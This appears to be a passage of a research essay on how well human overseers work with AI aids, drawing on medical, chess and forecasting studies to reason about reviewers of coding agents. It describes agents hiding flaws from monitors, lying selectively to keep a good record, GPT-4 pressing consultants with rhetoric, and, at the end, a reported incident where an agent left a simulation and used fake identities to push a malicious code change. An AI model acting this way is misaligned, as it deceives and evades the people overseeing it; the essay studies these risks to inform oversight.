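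A second trial with GPT-4 had a better result. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested how physicians decide on treatment and further care. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, 92 physicians took part, and the AI raised scores by 6.5 points (interval 2.7 to 10.2) but added about two minutes per case. The difference in results could come from the task, the scoring or the way physicians used the chatbot.

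People may not notice such delays. Margondai and colleagues describe a trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI tools from early 2025 but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Asking reviewers whether a monitor helps them is therefore a poor substitute for measuring its effect.

Lie detection is closer to an overseer's job. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people judged whether written accounts of accidents, operations and missed deadlines were true. Each account came with a verdict from a fictitious AI that was right either 54% or 89% of the time. People followed the more accurate AI more closely. But they departed further from an AI's verdicts when it was more confident, especially when it called a statement a lie. Departing from the verdicts either made the judgements less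 accurate or had no effect.

Loconte and colleagues attribute this partly to people overestimating their own skill at spotting lies. People also tend to assume that others are honest, and accusing someone of lying has social consequences. A reviewer might feel less awkward about accusing a coding agent. The result is still unwelcome for anyone designing a monitor, because the alerts people most need to believe are confident warnings that the agent is lying.

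### How often each failure happens

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, estimated how often people reject right advice and how often they accept wrong advice, using ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and fake reviews. The AI was right in 77% of cases. In about 21% of cases it disagreed with the person's first answer and was right, and in 13% it disagreed and was wrong. When it disagreed, people adopted the right advice only 34% of the time and resisted the wrong advice 80% of the time.

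People's correct overrides saved about 0.80 × 13 = 10.4 cases in every hundred, and their wrong overrides lost about 0.66 × 21 = 13.9. Teams with these averages would therefore fail the condition for synergy given earlier, finishing about 3.5 points behind the AI. Under-reliance lost far more cases than over-reliance, which lost only about 0.20 × 13 = 2.6. This was mainly because people usually kept their own answer whether or not the AI was right, and partly because the AI was right in most disagreements.

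These people seem to have been far less swayed by advice than Dratsch's radiologists. The tasks differed in many ways, but one likely reason is that Berger and colleagues' participants already had an answer when they received advice contradicting it, whereas the radiologists saw the suggestion while making up their minds.

### A success in breast screening

The most impressive result comes from a Swedish trial that assigned 105,934 women at random to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. Gommers and colleagues published the final results in January 2026. As Sánchez reports them, radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening. Another 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 came to light between screenings. The share of cancers that screening caught, called its sensitivity, was therefore

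6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80.5% with AI support,

compared with 73.8% without it. Both groups had a specificity of 98.5%, meaning that screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Reading workload fell by 44%, which suggests that most scans in the AI group had one reader instead of two.

This is strong evidence of augmentation, and it comes from ordinary practice rather than a test set full of planted errors. The trial can't show synergy because it had no group in which the AI read the scans alone. The higher sensitivity comes mostly from finding more cancers at screening. The drop in cancers diagnosed between screenings could be due to chance, and the trial didn't measure whether women lived longer or whether some of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

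The Swedish result is consistent with the finding that radiologists miss cancers when the AI does. Almost a third of the AI suggestions in Dratsch's main set were wrong, as were 28 of the 60 in Taib's. The AI makes far fewer mistakes in real screening, so the average result can improve even if radiologists do worse on the scans it gets wrong.

Routine use of AI may also weaken unaided skill. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopy in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unaided examinations before their clinics adopted AI and in 22.4% afterwards. Margondai and colleagues note that the study covered only 19 doctors and that the two groups of patients differed in ways that affect detection. The evidence is weak, but it matters for any plan in which people take over when the AI fails.

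### What predicts a good result

In the 2026 review, teams in which the human and the AI handled different parts of a task showed larger gains over people alone (p = 0.005) and did better relative to whichever of the two was stronger alone (p = 0.031). The 2024 review found no significant effect of dividing the work, but only three of its experiments had assigned the parts in advance.

The advantage makes sense, because people who handle a separate part of the task don't have to decide in every case whether to overrule the AI. In code review, the AI could list every function that the tests never reach, and the reviewer could decide which ones matter. But the statistical evidence is thin. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and correcting for even two tests would normally require a p-value below 0.025. Experiments that divide the work may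 also differ in other ways, such as using tasks that are easy to divide.

AI explanations have a mixed record. They were associated with larger gains over people working alone in the 2026 review (p = 0.002) but made no significant difference in the 2024 review. In one of Berger's datasets, expert dermatologists did no better when the AI explained its verdict than when it gave only the verdict. Cabrera and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations made people trust an AI more whether it was right or wrong. An explanation helps an overseer who can check it, but it also gives a persuader more opportunity to argue its case.

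None of these studies randomly assigned people to think or not think before seeing the AI's answer, so the evidence on whether this helps is indirect. The physicians in the diagnostic trial had to write out evidence for and against each diagnosis, and access to GPT-4 still barely helped them. When people faced a manipulative chatbot, as described earlier, making them write a reply to each warning had no clear benefit.

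Berger and colleagues tested a more thorough way to keep a person's judgement independent. A person and an AI each answer without seeing the other's response. If they agree, that answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who also hasn't seen the AI's advice decides. This procedure was 4.45 points more accurate on average than showing people the AI's advice, and it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

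The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where the AI was right, about twice as often as people took its advice directly. But they rejected the AI's answer in only 47% of the disagreements where it was wrong, well below the usual 80%. These rounded averages imply that the procedure would be right about 77% of the time, the same as the AI alone. Berger and colleagues simulated the procedure by combining answers that people had already given, so it still needs a live trial.

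An overseer may do better to hear from the AI aid before forming a view and from the AI persuader afterward. Forming a view first seems to make people harder to persuade, which helps against the persuader but hurts when an honest aid is right. A reviewer of a coding agent's work might therefore do best to consult the aid early, reach a view, and only then read the agent's case, though no one has tested that order.

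### Aids that mislead by accident

Margondai and colleagues cite Green's 2022 survey of 41 government policies that require people to oversee algorithms. Green concluded that people largely can't do what the policies ask of them, and that such policies can create a false sense of security. These algorithms weren't trying to get past their overseers. The AI in these studies made mistakes by accident or because researchers had planted them, and it usually gave its verdict without defending it.

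The cases also didn't adapt to avoid detection. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, makes the general point that "nature is honest". It can be hard to understand, but it doesn't set out to deceive the people studying it, as rivals in business or war may. A coding agent, unlike a tumour, could learn which flaws the monitor misses, and it would then have a reason to favour them.

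A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose reviewers catch 71% of flaws unaided and 39% when a monitor stays silent, like the British readers, and assume that they catch 95% of the flaws that it flags. If the monitor flags a share f of all flaws, reviewers catch

95f + 39(1 − f) percent of them.

The monitor raises the reviewers' score above the 71% they get without it only if it flags more than about 57% of flaws. If it flags 90%, their score rises to about 89%. If a new agent learns to hide flaws so well that the monitor flags only half, their score falls to 67%, which is worse than having no monitor.

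## What computer-assisted chess showed

A chess opponent, unlike a tumour, tries to exploit every mistake that a player and their computer make. Chess also offers nearly thirty years of results for people working with AI. In 1997 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. The next year he tried using chess programs, called engines, as partners. *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010) describes the first match of this "advanced chess", against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, where each player had a PC beside the board. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers, but with them the two drew 3–3. Kasparov concluded that the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

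### The amateurs of 2005

Freestyle chess went further by letting entrants use any help they liked, including several computers and other people. The Playchess website held an event with seven-minute games in August 2004 and a tournament with $20,000 in prizes in 2005. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the 2005 tournament as team ZackS. They were rated about 1,700 and 1,400, and some of their opponents were rated 1,000 points higher. By the Elo formula given earlier, a player that far behind has an expected score of about 0.3% without computers.

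Cramton and Stephen explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They used three ordinary PCs. On each turn they usually chose up to three candidate moves, either from their own experience or because the engines agreed on them. They split the analysis between them and compared how different engines, mainly Shredder and Fritz, judged the most promising lines. They also knew how each engine evaluated certain types of position.

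They won the final against a grandmaster's team 2.5–1.5, with one win and three draws. In the game they won, they used an opening that Stephen had tested in hundreds of games on Playchess, including a key move he had found in a correspondence game. Later in that game, they rejected the move that nearly every engine preferred.

Kasparov's famous explanation was that a weak human with a machine and a better process had beaten a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, a strong human with a machine and a worse process.

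### Who won, and with what

The table lists the first six finals in this tournament series, mostly from the reports collected in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007).

| Final | Winner | People and equipment |
|---|---|---|
| June 2005 | ZackS | Two amateurs with three ordinary PCs |
| April 2006 | Zor_Champ | A team relying on Hydra, a chess machine with 64 processors |
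| July 2006 | Rajlich | The programmer of the engine Rybka, himself an international master |
| October 2006 | Xakru | Jiri Dufek and Roman Chytilek, with engines |
| March 2007 | Flying Saucers | A Danish club player with a dual-core PC |
| June 2007 | Rajlich | The same programmer and his wife, also an international master |

Kasparov was right that a high chess rating wasn't enough. In the June 2007 qualifying tournament, none of the grandmasters reached the final. But Cramton and Stephen were weak only at chess without a computer and were very good at using engines, so "weak human" is a misleading description of them. A better process also didn't always outweigh better equipment. Hydra's two entries failed to get past the main tournament in 2005, partly because of operator and program errors, but Hydra won a year later with more processors. ZackS came 54th of 112 in the June 2007 qualifier,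 though Cramton reached another final in 2008.

This suggests that the best reviewer of AI-written code may be someone who has practised with the monitor for months, even if a colleague knows more about payment software. But practice with an AI isn't always enough, as the coached debaters found.

Engines playing alone were already strong competitors. In March 2006, a Rybka engine running on a single Pentium with no human intervention won the qualifying stage (Nickel, *Freestyle tournament*). In June 2007, a 32-processor machine called Mission Control, also unattended, won the qualifier, and five of the ten finalists were engines playing alone. Mission Control came only sixth in the final (Nickel 2007, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*). A human-led team won, but that would have happened about half the time by chance, so the win is weak evidence by itself. But finalists knew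 in advance whom they would face, and human teams used that time to prepare.

Arno Nickel, who wrote many of these reports, also played Hydra. He is a grandmaster of correspondence chess, in which players have days to choose each move and may consult engines. He won two games against an older version of Hydra in a match that lasted six months, then drew a third with a newer version in December 2005. Hydra had beaten Michael Adams 5.5 to 0.5 in June of that year. Adams was ranked seventh in the world and had no computer help. Nickel did far better than Adams, but he had engine help and far more time, so the results can't show how much each helped.

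*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares the quality of play rather than the results. It used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to judge 850 freestyle performances and a similar number by engines from the same years. Freestyle entrants supplied 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choices, but the freestyle group's errors were slightly larger than the engines'. The freestyle group also included some engines playing without human help, which makes the comparison less clear.

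### When people stopped adding strength

By 2014 the human advantage was small. Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, gives results after 18 of 29 rounds of a tournament with both human-engine teams and engines playing alone. In games between the two, the teams won 24, drew 59 and lost 13, a score of 53.5 out of 96. Turning the Elo formula around gives the rating gap:

gap = 400 × log₁₀(0.557 / 0.443) ≈ 40 points.

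The 95% interval runs from about −3 to 84 points, so the teams may have had almost no advantage. They also played White, which moves first, in 54 of the 96 games. Weighting games as White and as Black equally reduces the estimate to about 31 points. The teams had four wins, 22 draws and four losses against Cryptic, a private engine that ran on unusually powerful hardware.

In 2017 an engine playing alone won a freestyle tournament with $20,000 in prizes, and the best human-engine team came third. Kasparov said the same year that he was confident a team with a good operator could beat the best computers.

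Correspondence players remained useful alongside engines for longer because they had more time. Jon Edwards won the 32nd world championship, but his essay about it, *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023), is gloomy. He recalls an earlier game in which a respected opening book recommended castling. The engines of the time also chose it because it kept an extra pawn, though it led to a drawn endgame. Edwards found a rook move that led to a winning endgame too far ahead for the engines to calculate. He thinks engines based on neural networks have nearly ended such opportunities. In the championship, he spent 37 moves manoeuvring to make an opponent advance one pawn, and the game still ended in a draw. He won two games in the event, one of them because of a clerical error.

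Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, reports that the next championship ended with 126 draws and ten wins, all ten the result of a player's death. Ten players shared the title. The 34th final began in December 2024, and Tani (2026), in the following year's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, reports that 54% of its games had finished, all as draws.

Draws now make up about 98% of games in many correspondence tournaments, Nickel (2025) writes in *Not all draws are the same*. He helped organise an event to test a system that gives unequal points for some draws, depending on who has more material left. At a 98% draw rate, a player who won every decisive game would score only 51%, which corresponds to a rating advantage of about 7 points.

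The draw rate doesn't directly compare human-engine teams with engines alone, because everyone in these tournaments is allowed to use an engine. Human judgement may also still improve play without producing wins, if both sides already play well enough to draw. But some entrants presumably just copy their engine's first choice, and if judgement still made much difference, careful players should be beating them.

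The tournaments from 2005 to 2007 are good evidence that human-computer teams once beat chess engines, and the 2014 results suggest that the teams still had a small advantage then. People often confuse this with the claim that teams still beat engines today, which the recent results don't support. A fair test would have teams play the best current engines at correspondence speed, with nobody helping the engines.

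Human judgement can also do harm. In *Is chess a draw?* (2026), a correspondence player rated 2518 describes trusting instinct over the engine in a level position. The move worsened the player's position by the equivalent of almost three pawns, according to the engine, and turned a likely draw into a nearly certain loss.

### What the human did

People helped partly by choosing between engines. Nickel describes a game from 2014 in which Black could exchange pieces or continue an attack with a queen move. Several engines rated the position as a draw either way, so Black exchanged and drew. The queen move would have won, and Black's opponent had noticed its strength because another engine, Komodo, was analysing it.

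The same position shows how people directed an engine's search. In later tests, Stockfish took three minutes to find the queen move, and another leading engine, Houdini, took 80 minutes to show any advantage for Black. When someone entered the queen move and the obvious replies, Stockfish found the winning idea in about half a minute.

Both jobs can be automated. A program can run several engines at once and spend longer on moves they disagree about. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh (2024) built a simulated team from the strong engine Leela and Maia, a network trained to play like a human. Another network learned to recognise when each partner had the advantage, and did so better than a chess expert. The team's potential for synergy was high, which suggests that a weaker partner can still contribute. But in this experiment a machine also chose between the partners. Better engines and faster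 computers reduce the need to direct the search at all. Nickel noted in 2014 that standard PCs had become reliable in many endgames that once gave them trouble.

Opening preparation remained an advantage for longer because it rewarded months of patient work before a game. Edwards and his opponents can now use a public database that evaluates every opening move with neural networks. Human operators still slowed their teams down and sometimes entered the wrong move. This fits the earlier formula for team accuracy, in which the human contributes less as the aid improves.

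*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, argues that the human role can shift from choosing moves with an engine to organising the work of increasingly independent machines, rather than disappear. That may be true of preparation and research. In games, for now, an ordinary player with a current engine would beat any unaided grandmaster, but there is no good evidence that the player makes the engine any stronger.

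### How good a guide chess is

Chess probably gives too optimistic a picture of how overseers would fare against AI persuaders, because a chess opponent can influence a player only by moving pieces. A coding agent can talk a reviewer out of trusting a monitor that is right, but Topalov had no such way to undermine Kasparov's trust in his engine.

The engine also was not built to mislead its user. Cramton and Stephen could learn its weaknesses through practice because every game ended in an undisputed result. A reviewer who approves work with a hidden flaw may not find out for months, if ever. The experiments on consistently wrong assistants showed that people keep following bad advice when they get no feedback. Even in chess, Nickel found that teams gained by aiming for positions that the opposing engine was known to misjudge. An AI persuader could similarly aim for cases that a monitor is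 known to misjudge.

Freestyle chess players also had far more time than an overseer usually has in a live conversation. Many wanted games longer than an hour a side, mainly to give the humans a better chance to contribute. Opponents could also buy much the same engines, whereas an overseer's AI assistant may be weaker than the AI persuader.

In other ways, the comparison with chess may make overseers' prospects look worse than they are. The agreed score that helped players learn also helped make them redundant, because developers could test changes to an engine over thousands of games and keep the ones that won. There is no such clear score for whether a person was right to be persuaded, so automating an overseer's judgement may take longer. Everything relevant to a chess move is also on the board, whereas a code reviewer can run a new test or phone the team that supposedly relies on the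 new version, and may know things about the bank that the monitor hasn't been given.

The high number of draws is also less discouraging for an overseer than for a chess player. An overseer doesn't have to defeat the persuader, only avoid approving something false, which is more like holding a draw. Correspondence players with engines almost never lose, even to the best players in the world, although their engines do most of the analysis and are as strong as their opponents'.

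## What AI-assisted forecasting shows

Forecasting questions, like chess games, eventually get a clear result. But forecasting is closer to an overseer's job in one respect, because nobody knows the right answer when the forecaster gives theirs. As Epoch AI points out, an AI can't have memorised the answer in training. A reviewer who approves a software release is also predicting that it won't fail.

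In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) recalls that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts often disagreed about the Cold War, and wondered what "expert" meant. One way to answer that question is to score people's forecasts, which researchers do to identify "superforecasters", people with a record of exceptional accuracy.

### The Brier score

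The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecaster's probabilities and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave an event, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and N is the number of questions. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a forecaster gives a bill a 60% chance of passing and an AI model gives it 80%, so their average is 70%.

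| | Forecaster (60%) | Model (80%) | Average (70%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bill passes | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| The bill fails | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.49 |

Either way, the average scores 0.01 better than the midpoint of the two scores, which is 0.10 if the bill passes and 0.50 if it fails. The advantage always equals a quarter of the squared gap between the forecasts, here 0.2² / 4. The average can't beat both parties on a single question, but it can over several if each party is closer on some of them. Suppose a second bill also passes, and this time the forecaster said 80% and the model 60%. Each of them scores 0.10 over the two bills, while their average scores 0.09.

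### People with an AI assistant

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, tested whether an AI assistant improves ordinary people's forecasts. In November 2023, 991 online participants each forecast six numbers for the end of December, such as the dollar's price in roubles. All of them could consult a chatbot. One group's chatbot was GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to reason like a superforecaster. A second group's was the same model, instructed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar things have happened before). The control group had a weaker, older model that gave no forecasts.

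Because the answers were quantities, the researchers measured each forecast's distance from the true value and rescaled it so that they could average across questions. The average error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the good assistant and 0.64 with the bad one, reductions of 24% and 28%. The difference between the two assisted groups could be due to chance. But the bad assistant's own forecasts were worse. When the researchers asked for them directly, it missed the true values by between 13% and 471%, and the good assistant missed by between 4% and 55%.

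Part of this surprising result comes from one question about Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the computing power behind the currency. Some participants may have confused it with Bitcoin's price, and those with the bad assistant happened to give much higher numbers, which were closer to the truth. Without that question, the good assistant reduced error by 41% and the bad one by 29%. The researchers decided to exclude this question only after seeing the data.

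If the benefit came only from good advice, the bad assistant should have helped much less than it did. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model made people deliberate more. That is plausible, but bad advice can also be informative. Someone with no idea how many commercial flights operate worldwide on New Year's Eve learns something from an estimate that is 46% too high, and the people with the bad assistant did best on that question. The experiment can't separate the effect of such information from the effect of thinking harder, and *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) likewise notes that it doesn't isolate the cause.

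The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, and it didn't score the AI's own forecasts on the same scale as people's. It therefore shows that a capable assistant helped more than a weak one, but not whether people and AI together forecast better than either would alone. It also offers little reassurance about persuaders, because the weak assistant was careless but didn't argue for a particular wrong answer, whereas Claude sometimes did in the quiz experiment.

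A pilot study, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), did score the AI separately. Teams of three people forecast live questions from the betting site Polymarket. Some teams had help from one of four AI models, and Ming later sorted their members by how they had used it.

| | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
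| Used the AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone (average of four models) | – | 0.055 |

The 42 people with AI averaged about 0.136, barely better than people without it and far worse than the AI alone. The nine who reasoned with the AI did better than the AI alone, but they also scored higher on tests of curiosity, intellectual humility and reasoning, so their method may not explain the result. The groups are tiny, and the scores within them vary surprisingly little for people who answered only ten questions each (the 95% interval for the people without AI runs from 0.144 to 0.150), which is a good reason to wait for the replication Ming is planning.

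Ming also gave 30 other people a model that asked questions and withheld its answers. Those who would otherwise have copied the model scored 0.149, about the same as people with no AI. For them, at least, getting answers seems to have helped more than being asked questions. Users rated their satisfaction at only about 1 or 2 out of 10.

The nine people who used the AI to check an existing guess did worse than if they had answered 50% every time. According to Ming, they used it to strengthen their reasoning rather than challenge it. Forming a view first may protect an overseer from a persuader, but if this result holds up, it suggests that the overseer may then interpret what an honest aid says as agreement.

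### AI forecasters against the best people

Schoenegger and colleagues warned that people's contribution to forecasting might be temporary, as it was in chess. In an earlier tournament, GPT-4's forecasts had been significantly less accurate than the median forecast of a human crowd. By 2026, the best AI systems had roughly caught up with the best human forecasters.

ForecastBench, a continuously updated test, has two kinds of question. Dataset questions ask about regularly published figures, such as share prices. Market questions come from prediction sites and often concern one-off events. In July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast. A system from the company Cassi AI became the first AI system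 to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* had put superforecasters ahead on those questions, by 80.3 points to 75.8.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024 and the AI systems have kept improving since. The institute compares superforecasters with AI systems by statistical extrapolation, which it admits grows less reliable over time. It plans a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

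Cassi's system combines forecasts from several AI models, and the human benchmark is a median of many people. On market questions, forecasters also receive the current market price, which reflects many bettors' judgements, so the comparison isn't quite between people alone and AI alone. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line* that 442 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the price they were given. After a correction for the number of forecasters tested, none, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters, did better. Most would have improved their scores by copying the price.

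The forecasting site Metaculus runs a tournament series, FutureEval, that gives a more up-to-date comparison. Ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI bots answer the same questions, and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus combines the forecasts within each group, taking the median for yes-or-no questions, and compares the two results.

The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 points in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a lead of 0.26 points in the summer tournament, a difference that could easily be chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. Adding weaker bots to the AI team made it worse. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, so an overseer shouldn't expect many mediocre monitors to make up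 for a lack of good ones.

In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI had won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) compares recent tournament results to exhibition matches, although he works with a company whose AI forecaster came third in the spring cup. He also says that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. If the Metaculus professionals do too, they had AI's help in their near-tie with AI, so the result reflects less well on them.

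In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment argues for combining superforecasters with AI. None of these contests tests that approach, because none scores a team of superforecasters and the best AI systems against each alone.

### Why an average can gain where a person loses

In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) had four language models forecast 4,974 questions for which a market, a crowd or a statistical model already had a forecast. The language models did not see the existing forecasts. The best language model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts. However, a statistical combination of language-model and existing forecasts, weighted using questions that had already resolved, scored 3.35% better than the existing forecasts alone (95% interval 1.8% to 4.9%).

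Their algebra also shows how a person can lose by adjusting an AI's number. Let g be the AI's forecast and f the person's own. The final forecast is

g + λ(f − g),

where λ is how far it moves from the AI's number toward the person's. Compared with using the AI's number unchanged, the Brier score changes by

2λM + λ²A.

A is the average squared difference between the person's forecast (f) and the AI's (g). M is the average of the disagreement (f − g) multiplied by the AI's error (g − o), and it is negative when the person tends to depart from the AI's forecast in the direction of the actual outcome (o). Suppose the AI alone scores 0.10, A is 0.04 (a typical disagreement of 20 percentage points) and M is −0.01.

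| Final forecast | λ | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's number | 0 | 0.1000 |
| A quarter of the way to the person's | 0.25 | 0.0975 |
| Halfway | 0.5 | 0.1000 |
| The person's own number | 1 | 0.1200 |

This person knows something the AI doesn't, but only enough to justify moving the AI's forecast a quarter of the way toward their own estimate. Moving it more than halfway makes it worse than the AI's original. People who adjust an AI's forecast rarely know where that limit is, and they may move it furthest when they are most overconfident. A fixed weight, based on how past disagreements turned out, avoids that problem.

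A person who sees the AI's forecast first may also drift toward it and lose some of the independence that made their opinion useful. Tiwari and colleagues found this effect in models. Showing a model the existing forecast beforehand cut the potential gain from combining the two forecasts by about half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072. They didn't test people, and their models were fairly weak and had no web search.

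Averaging human and AI forecasts doesn't always help. In a tournament to predict which new ventures would succeed, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that averaging the best human's predictions with the best model's did no better than the model alone, and no other human-model pairing helped either. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a field experiment in retail in which automated forecasts did best when uncertainty was high and the forecasts were short-term. But Carro and colleagues cite work by Abels and Lenaerts (2025) in which mixed groups of people and models did better than groups of only people or only models. The gain depends on people and models making different errors, and sometimes they make the same ones, which averaging can't correct. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that top human and AI forecasters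 have both underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it has since solved one.

The bank in the payment-software example could have its reviewer and its monitor each estimate the probability that a change is faulty, without seeing the other's estimate, and let a program combine the two. This would also limit the coding agent's influence. If the reviewer's estimate had a weight of a quarter, an agent that persuaded the reviewer to lower it by 40 points would lower the result by only 10. But a fixed weight would also limit the influence of a reviewer who had found proof of a fault, so the bank would have to let anyone stop the release by presenting evidence that others can check.

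### Scoring an adviser

Scoring can show which adviser deserves trust, but it takes a lot of questions when the advisers are close. In the spring Metaculus tournament, the professionals' lead of 1.25 points had a margin of error of 3.62 points after 99 questions. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so to establish a lead of that size Metaculus would need about

99 × (3.62 / 1.25)² ≈ 830 questions.

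The results also come late. A new system waits 50 days to appear on ForecastBench's main leaderboard, but the bank's reviewer has to decide before tomorrow's release. Byun and Wilder point out that collecting an AI's predictions and comparing them with one's own takes few resources, unlike finding out what is true. An overseer can therefore quickly learn how often an adviser disagrees with them, but finding out who was right takes much longer.

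The Brier score rewards honesty in a forecaster who cares only about the score. Someone who believes that an event is 70% likely can expect a penalty of 0.21 for saying so and 0.25 for claiming 90%. But the difference is trivial to a persuader that cares about the verdict. Exaggerating this much on one question in 100 adds 0.0004 to its average penalty, and even total confidence in a falsehood adds at most 0.01. A coding agent could therefore keep an excellent record by being honest about routine changes and lying about the one that contains a back door.

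The agent could also rely on claims that nobody will ever score. Suppose it says that the bank will lose its biggest client if it delays the release. If the reviewer then approves the release, nobody learns whether the agent was right. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional forecasts about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Questions about cause and effect are even harder to score, because they compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The institute is studying them in *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows.

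Software is more like *Freeciv* than an election in this respect. The bank can run the old and new versions side by side on a copy of its payment system. The reviewer can also ask the agent for predictions that can be checked within minutes, such as whether a certain test will pass on a clean machine. The reviewer, not the agent, should choose those questions. The reviewer then needs to see the results, because people discounted a consistently wrong adviser only when they had feedback.

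## What has been observed outside experiments

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers told an AI which answer to argue for. In a study at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), consultants prompted similar behaviour just by questioning an AI's work. Walsh reports in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* that 72 of the firm's employees used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. This was an exercise with no client's money at stake, but the participants were professionals doing a task much like their usual work.

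### Consultants who questioned GPT-4

For *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, Steven Randazzo, Katherine Kellogg and four colleagues logged every exchange between the consultants and GPT-4, a total of 4,339 prompts. In many of these exchanges, a consultant was trying to validate an answer, for instance by asking for a justification. The researchers sorted the tactics in GPT-4's replies into the three categories of classical rhetoric. Appeals to credibility (ethos) included apologising for an error while calling it minor. Appeals to logic (logos) included comparisons with precise-looking figures, and appeals to emotion (pathos) included praising the consultant's assessment and writing as "we".

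GPT-4 escalated as the challenges continued, first supplying more statistics to support its recommendation. If the consultant pushed further, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be open, but didn't change its conclusion. After that it used a wider mix of all three kinds of appeal. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that GPT-4 produced large amounts of unrequested data, which could lead users to override their own expert judgement. This resembles the flood of claims that seems to make AI persuasive in the laboratory.

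There is little evidence on whether the consultants' decisions suffered. Randazzo warns that people may accept an answer because the model has persuaded them or worn them down, but Walsh doesn't say how many consultants gave in or how many recommended the wrong brand. The commentator Downes doubts that the task had a correct answer. If it didn't, a consultant who gave in wasn't necessarily making a mistake.

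The number of participants is also unclear. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives it as 244. The most likely explanation is that 244 consultants did the exercise and 72 of them challenged the model. In that case, 172, or 70%, never challenged it. That would worry me less if they had checked its work some other way.

 In oversight, a reviewer who never asks is a bigger problem than one who asks and gets a sales pitch.

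Skills4Good AI's *Is AI persuasion bombing you* reports that GPT-4 escalated in all 132 attempts at validation. This may be partly because the categories used to classify its replies are broad enough to include honest ones. For example, an analyst who apologised for a mistake and then showed the correct calculation would be using both ethos and logos. It is also appropriate to defend an answer that is correct.

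The model dates from 2023, as Downes points out, so the study can't show how current models respond to a challenge. Newer models don't necessarily give way more easily. GPT-5 never conceded in the experiments on consistently wrong assistants, although it had instructions to persuade.

The researchers advise people to check facts outside the chat because they think questioning the model triggers the persuasion. A consultant who asks GPT-4 whether a sales figure is right gets another argument, but could instead check the company's accounts, which don't change in response to questions. The researchers also recommend separate AI "judge agents" to criticise the model's output. Walsh reports no test of either idea. Leaving the chat may not be enough, since the freelancers who spent 20 minutes researching GPT-4's answers online did no better than if they had accepted all of them.

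### An agent that tried to win over a software maintainer

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how well AI agents could solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 went beyond the simulation and proposed a malicious change to a real open-source program. Without being told to deceive anyone, the agent invented several identities and used them to press the program's maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused.

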